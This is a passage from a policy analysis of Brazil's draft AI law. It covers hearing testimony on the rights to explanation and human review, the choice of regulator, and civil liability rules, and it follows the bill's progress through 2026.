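Renato Leite Monteiro, who spoke for Data Privacy Brasil and Twitter, said that a right to an explanation should give people useful information about how a system reached its decision, so that they can challenge it, but should not require publishing source code. Other speakers doubted that companies could always provide this information. Luca Belli, a law professor, said that a developer whose algorithm has 50,000 variables may not know how to explain its results. Viégas said that researchers can sometimes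 explain particular decisions but cannot yet give a general explanation of a whole system. Rená said that if a company cannot explain why its tool discriminates, it should not offer the tool to the public.

Human review caused a similar disagreement. Bruno Miragem of Brasilcon, a consumer law institute, thought a right to review in every situation was impractical. He suggested limiting the right to high-risk situations, or letting people ask for an audit of the system's criteria instead of a review of their own case. Rená pointed out that Brazil's data protection law does not guarantee that a human will carry out the review.

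To see how the draft's rules would apply, suppose a company uses software to screen job applications, and the software rejects a woman with a three-year gap in her career.

1. **Notice.** Before using the system on her, the company should have told her that it was automated, what it decided, what part humans played and which kinds of personal data it used (Article 7).
2. **Explanation.** She can ask, free of charge, for the main factors in her rejection, the data used and its source, and how much the software contributed to the decision. The company has fifteen days to answer in language she can understand, and can extend this once by another fifteen if the case is complex (Article 8).
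3. **Challenge.** She can correct wrong data and contest the decision. If the software treated the gap as a sign of unreliability when she had been caring for a parent, she could argue that it had failed to take proper account of her as an individual (Article 9).
4. **Human review.** She can ask for a person to review the decision, because losing a job opportunity significantly affects her interests. If the company proves that human review is impossible, it must find another effective way to reconsider her case (Article 10).

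If the company does not resolve her complaint, she can take it to the authority and also to court. None of this entitles her to the job. The draft sets no deadline for the review itself, so the company might answer her questions in two weeks but reconsider its decision only after hiring someone else.

The right to human review is broader than Miragem advised, because it depends on the decision's effect, not on whether the system is on the high-risk list. But it does not cover trivial decisions. If a decision is irreversible or could endanger someone's life, Article 11 requires a human to make the final decision, even if no one asks.

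The commission was less accommodating to the doubts about explanation. Under Article 8, applicants can ask about the main factors in a specific decision, which Viégas thought could sometimes be explained, and about the logic of the system, which may be much harder to explain. The article has no exception for systems too complex to explain and, unlike the articles on documentation and impact assessments, does not mention trade secrets.

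### One regulator or many?

Hartmann told the commission that Brazil needed a specific, independent agency for AI. Fernando Filgueiras, a professor at the Federal University of Goiás, doubted that a single body could regulate such varied uses and preferred to coordinate existing bodies. The computer scientist Virgílio Almeida warned that a new agency would struggle to recruit experts because the private sector was competing for them. Raquel Lima Saraiva saw little sense in creating an authority to enforce a law that contained only principles. Her objection applied to Bill 21/2020 and has less force against the draft, which gives an authority many duties.

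Most speakers who addressed who should regulate AI wanted the existing regulators of banking, health and other sectors to take the lead, though several also saw a need for coordination. In the written submissions, business associations overwhelmingly opposed a new authority. The Economy Ministry's department for innovation and digital transformation suggested putting a national authority in charge of general policy and having sectoral bodies monitor companies.

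Articles 32 to 34 follow roughly this model. The executive would designate a central authority, which would issue rules, coordinate with sectoral regulators and maintain a permanent forum with them. It would also have more power over companies than the ministry's department had proposed, including the power to fine them up to 50 million reais per infringement. The draft leaves the government to decide whether the authority should be a new or an existing body, which was the most contentious part of the question.

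The draft did not meet two other requests. Several foreign experts, including Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem and María Paz Canales, had called for independent supervision, but the draft does not guarantee the authority's independence. Speakers from industry and civil society wanted a council with members from government, business, academia and civil society. Gallindo and Saraiva, who disagreed about much else, both supported one. The forum in Article 34, however, is only for public bodies. Everyone else could take part only through the consultations and hearings that the authority must hold before it makes rules.

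### The rules in 2026

By mid-2026 the two houses of Congress had not agreed on a text, so the final wording on risk classes, facial recognition and individual rights remained open. On 9 June, Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, postponed a vote on Bill 2338/2023. He said that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the text, was still the bill's rapporteur in late August (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026).

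Deputies also took up some of the same questions in separate bills. In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers that provides for human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). In July the full Chamber had a bill to regulate facial recognition cameras on its agenda, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara pode votar projeto sobre reconhecimento facial na próxima semana* (2026). Article 15 of the draft would have required a specific law of this kind before the police could use continuous facial recognition in public.

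## Why did the draft set liability rules that its own expert panel had advised against?

The commission devoted its tenth hearing panel, on 13 May 2022, to civil liability, the rules that decide who pays when an AI system causes harm. Under fault-based liability, victims must normally prove that whoever harmed them was at fault, for example by being careless, while strict liability removes that requirement. Bill 21/2020 favoured fault-based liability for AI. All four experts on the panel rejected that choice. Three of them also advised the commission to leave liability out of its own text, but the commission wrote a chapter on it.

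### The panel's advice

Anderson Schreiber, a professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, thought the provision in Bill 21/2020 was both pointless and wrong. In the Senado Federal's transcript of the hearing, he argues that a law that merely states a preference for one kind of liability makes little sense, because a later law would have to turn the preference into rules, making the first law unnecessary. He also argues that if Brazilian law favored any kind of liability, it was strict liability. The Civil Code already imposes strict liability on people whose activities are inherently risky for others, and the Consumer Protection Code imposes it on most suppliers.

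Mulholland said that under the bill, victims would have to identify a careless act by a developer, often without being able to find out why the system had behaved as it did.

Doneda, who was moderating with fellow commission member Filipe Medon, then asked whether the new bill should deal with liability at all. Schreiber answered "de jeito nenhum" (no way). Mulholland thought including liability rules would be harmful, and Guedes called it reckless.

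They mainly argued that Brazil already had the law it needed. Mulholland cited the consumer code for defective products, the Constitution for harm caused by public bodies, and the Civil Code's clause on risky activities for much of the rest. But she said the courts had seldom applied that clause, which makes it a less dependable safeguard than they suggested.

Guedes explained why a single rule would not work. A fully autonomous car replaces a human driver, while a medical app only recommends a treatment and a doctor decides whether to give it. If she had to choose one regime for the companies behind both products, she would choose strict liability, but she could not choose one regime for both the car's owner and the doctor. Brazilian courts already hold car owners strictly liable when a borrower carelessly causes an accident, so they would probably treat the owner of an autonomous car similarly.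 The consumer code, however, exempts independent professionals from strict liability, and she expected a doctor to remain liable only for fault.

She also distrusted specialised laws that include liability rules. For example, she said that Brazil's industrial property law confuses lost profits with unjust enrichment because experts in one field of law are not necessarily experts in another.

Medon asked whether a law could grade liability by risk. Mulholland described a European version, with strict liability for high risks, presumed fault for medium risks and ordinary fault-based liability for minimal ones. Presumed fault means that defendants have to prove they were not at fault. She found the scheme very interesting but thought Brazil had not debated it enough to adopt it. Guedes agreed and preferred to wait and see what Europe did. She remarked that Brazil hardly had any autonomous cars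 yet.

The fourth expert, Nelson Rosenvald of the Brazilian Institute for Civil Liability Studies, only partly agreed with Guedes, though she counted him on her side. He opposed the bill's rule on fault, wanted the debate to mature and warned that European solutions might not suit Brazil. But he never said that the new bill should omit liability. He thought presumed fault could work in some cases, especially where finding the error required expert examination. He also suggested limiting judges' discretion by adding a list of high-risk activities that could be changed to the Civil Code's general clause.

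Rosenvald was also less confident in existing law than Schreiber, who saw no gap in it. Rosenvald thought there could be one if a robot did something unpredictable and harmful while carrying out its normal task. The supplier could then say that the machine had worked perfectly and had no defect. He proposed setting standards in advance, such as a shutdown button and continued software updates, and treating a product that failed to meet them as defective.

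The experts were more enthusiastic about compulsory insurance. Mulholland suggested it along with compensation funds, to be paid for by those who profit from AI. Schreiber had supported such ideas for years but listed questions about them, including what kind of insurance to require, who would contribute to a fund and who would manage it. Guedes, who mentioned she acted for some insurers, said everyone recognised that insurance was the way forward.

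Clara Iglesias Keller, a member of the commission, said it was already clear that the bill should not contain liability rules, which was the panel's main advice. She asked instead how anyone could prove the harm. Mulholland and Guedes answered that the harder problem would be proving that the AI system had caused it.

### What other speakers proposed

Speakers on other panels wanted the law to address liability, though they disagreed about how. According to the Senado Federal's final report, Gallindo, of the technology association Brasscom, recommended the data protection law's approach, which he described as a modified form of fault-based liability. Crisleine Yamaji also supported it and was willing to reverse the burden of proof. She wanted it to apply beyond low-risk systems, so companies that had taken suitable precautions could have avoided strict liability even for dangerous uses.

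Hartmann called strict liability on its own the worst option. He argued that because AI is inherently unpredictable, the law should require companies to take specific precautions, not guarantee a result. Under his proposal, a company could commit to a detailed set of good practices and be exempt from strict liability if sued, or decline and face lawsuits without that exemption.

In response to the worry that strict liability would discourage innovation, Mulholland said that people had made the same prediction about the consumer code when it came into force, and industry had kept developing. Under strict liability, a company can still argue that something else caused the harm, and it knows in advance which risks it will have to pay for.

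Gustavo Camargo wanted liability to depend on the level of risk. He cited an October 2020 European Parliament resolution that reserved fault-based liability for low-risk AI. He also wanted to divide responsibility among the many companies that may contribute to one product, so that the weakest suppliers did not bear too much of it. Dora Kaufmann likewise wanted to distinguish between developers, suppliers and different kinds of users.

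### The rules in the draft

The commission chose a version of Camargo's proposal. Article 27 of the draft requires a supplier or operator that causes harm to repair it in full, however autonomous the system was. This deals with part of Rosenvald's gap, because a company could not blame the machine's independence. The article then sets two standards:

- For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, suppliers and operators are strictly liable, each to the extent of its part in the harm.
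- For other systems, the law presumes that whoever caused the harm was at fault, and the burden of proof is reversed in the victim's favour.

Under Article 28, a company escapes liability if it proves either that it did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it, or that the harm was caused solely by the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event. Article 29 leaves the consumer code in force for consumer cases, as Bill 21/2020 had done. The new rules would therefore have mattered most to people harmed outside a consumer relationship.

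One such person is the job applicant from the earlier example, whom a company's screening software rejected because of a three-year gap in her career. Suppose the software systematically marks down people who have taken time off to care for relatives. Because hiring is on the draft's high-risk list, she would not have to show that anyone had been careless, and the company could not escape liability by proving that it had tested the software thoroughly. But she would still have to prove that she had suffered a harm the law recognises, such as discrimination, and that the software had caused it. Her claim might fail if a recruiter had also read her application and rejected it for a different reason.

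If she sued both the employer and the software's developer, a court would have to decide how much each had contributed to the harm. The draft does not specify who must prove those shares, and she is the least able to see how the two companies worked together. Rosenvald had recommended a simpler rule for victims, under which the defendants would be jointly liable and could argue afterwards about who was at fault.

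For the second case, suppose an exporter uses a program to translate a contract with a foreign customer. The program drops "not" from a clause on late delivery, and the exporter has to pay a penalty it never meant to accept. Assume the consumer code does not apply, because the exporter bought the program for its business. Translation is not on the high-risk list. The exporter must show its loss and that the mistranslation caused it. The supplier must then prove that it was not at fault. It might produce test results and a clear warning not to rely on the program for legal documents. It could also argue that the exporter caused the whole loss by signing a contract nobody had checked.

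| What must be proved | Job applicant | Exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The applicant proves it | The exporter proves it |
| Causation | The applicant proves it | The exporter probably proves it |
| Fault | Irrelevant | The supplier must disprove it |
| A defence under Article 28 | The employer or developer proves it | The supplier proves it |

Article 27 is loosely worded on lower-risk systems. It presumes fault and then refers to reversing the burden of proof in general, which a court could take to cover causation as well. The exporter would then have an easier case on causation than the job applicant, although the draft treats the applicant's situation as more serious. The panel had warned that causation would be the main difficulty, but the draft does not clearly deal with it.

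Guedes's example of the doctor also shows the kind of conflict she had expected from a general rule. The draft classes systems that assist with diagnosis as high-risk, so a self-employed doctor who used one would apparently be strictly liable as its operator. Under the consumer code, the same doctor would be liable only for fault. Article 29 preserves the consumer code but adds that the draft's other rules still apply, without settling which should prevail.

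The draft has clearer advantages over Bill 21/2020. Under that bill's approach, the job applicant would probably have had to prove carelessness. Under the Civil Code, she could have argued that automated hiring is a risky activity, and Rosenvald thought that discrimination by AI already qualified as one. But she would have had to persuade a judge of this, which the draft's list would have made unnecessary.

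Hartmann's proposal had little effect on the liability chapter. Under Article 30, following a code of good practice can count as evidence of good faith when the authority sets a penalty, but it does not exempt a company from strict liability. For lower-risk systems, good practice could still help a company show that it was not at fault. The chapter also omits compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, the measures the panel had supported most strongly.

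### The European model

The resolution that Camargo cited made recommendations to the European Commission and had no legal force of its own. Like the draft, it applied strict liability to high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest. But the European Parliament combined strict liability with caps on compensation, which the draft lacks. The caps were two million euros for death or injury and one million for certain other losses. The resolution also required operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance.

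The two texts also differ on whom a victim can sue. The European Parliament's proposal mainly covered operators and left producers largely to existing product liability law. If several operators were responsible, each would be liable to the victim for the full amount. The draft covers developers and operators in the same article but holds each liable only for its share. This is worse for victims, especially if one of the companies cannot pay.

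Europe did not follow the resolution either. In September 2022, while the Brazilian commission was still drafting, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault easier to prove without introducing strict liability. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so following Guedes's advice to wait for Europe would have delayed the Brazilian draft for years.

### Did the commission answer the panel?

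The commission recorded the objection but did not answer it. Its final report notes that some speakers thought liability did not belong in the bill, because the subject was too complex for a general law and other laws already covered it. The commission then set this aside as a preliminary point and turned to the criticism of Bill 21/2020.

In the memorandum, the commission says it set two liability standards because the whole draft grades its rules by risk. This explains why a liability chapter would treat high-risk systems more strictly than others, but not why the draft should include such a chapter.

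The members did not take up the question at their last meetings either. On 1 December, according to Senado Federal's transcript, Mendes summarised the liability rules without mentioning the panel. Medon said that the commission had tried to avoid irresponsibility and "escudos de imunidade" (shields of immunity). Five days later, according to Senado Federal's record of that meeting, Cueva said that the report justified all the commission's political and technical choices, which overstated how well it justified the liability rules.

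Medon's remark may still be the best clue to the commission's thinking. He had written a book on AI and civil liability under Schreiber's supervision. Opening the panel in May, he said that the main aim should be full compensation for victims, and Article 27 begins with a duty to repair the harm in full. He also asked that morning about grading liability by risk and listing high-risk activities, so the commission was already considering the outline of its solution before the experts advised against it. The public record does not show who drafted the chapter.

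The commission could reasonably have replied that the experts had a different kind of bill in mind. Schreiber and Mulholland were thinking of a short bill of general principles, and Schreiber said that liability rules would be useful only if they were very specific. The commission then wrote a much more detailed draft, which defined suppliers and operators and listed the high-risk uses, so it included some of the distinctions the experts had found missing. This answers only part of their objection, since the draft still applies one standard to cars, hiring and medicine, but it makes the decision easier to understand.

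### The chapter after 2022

Pacheco's Bill 2338/2023 kept a chapter on liability, which senators soon tried to change. Gomes lists an amendment by Senator Weverton to prevent strict liability from applying to every high-risk system. Two others, by Senators Alessandro Vieira and Rogério Carvalho, favoured victims. They would have reversed the burden of proof whenever a victim showed that they were in a weak position, rather than according to criteria set by the judge. By 2024, the text under discussion had evidently moved away from the draft's automatic presumption of fault.

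The version that the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 dropped both the draft's standards. It leaves consumer cases to the consumer code and other cases to the Civil Code and special laws. To choose between strict and fault-based liability, courts are to consider how autonomous and risky the system is, who is involved and whether a particular regime already applies to them. The judge reverses the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

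The Senate's version of the bill eventually matched most of the panel's advice. Liability stayed in the bill, against Schreiber's wishes, but the chapter mainly directs courts to the laws that he and Mulholland had considered sufficient. The rule on proof addresses Mulholland's concern about victims who cannot see how a system works. The senators may have had other reasons for these changes, since Gomes's summary of the amendments does not connect them with the 2022 hearing. The Chamber of Deputies could still change the chapter.
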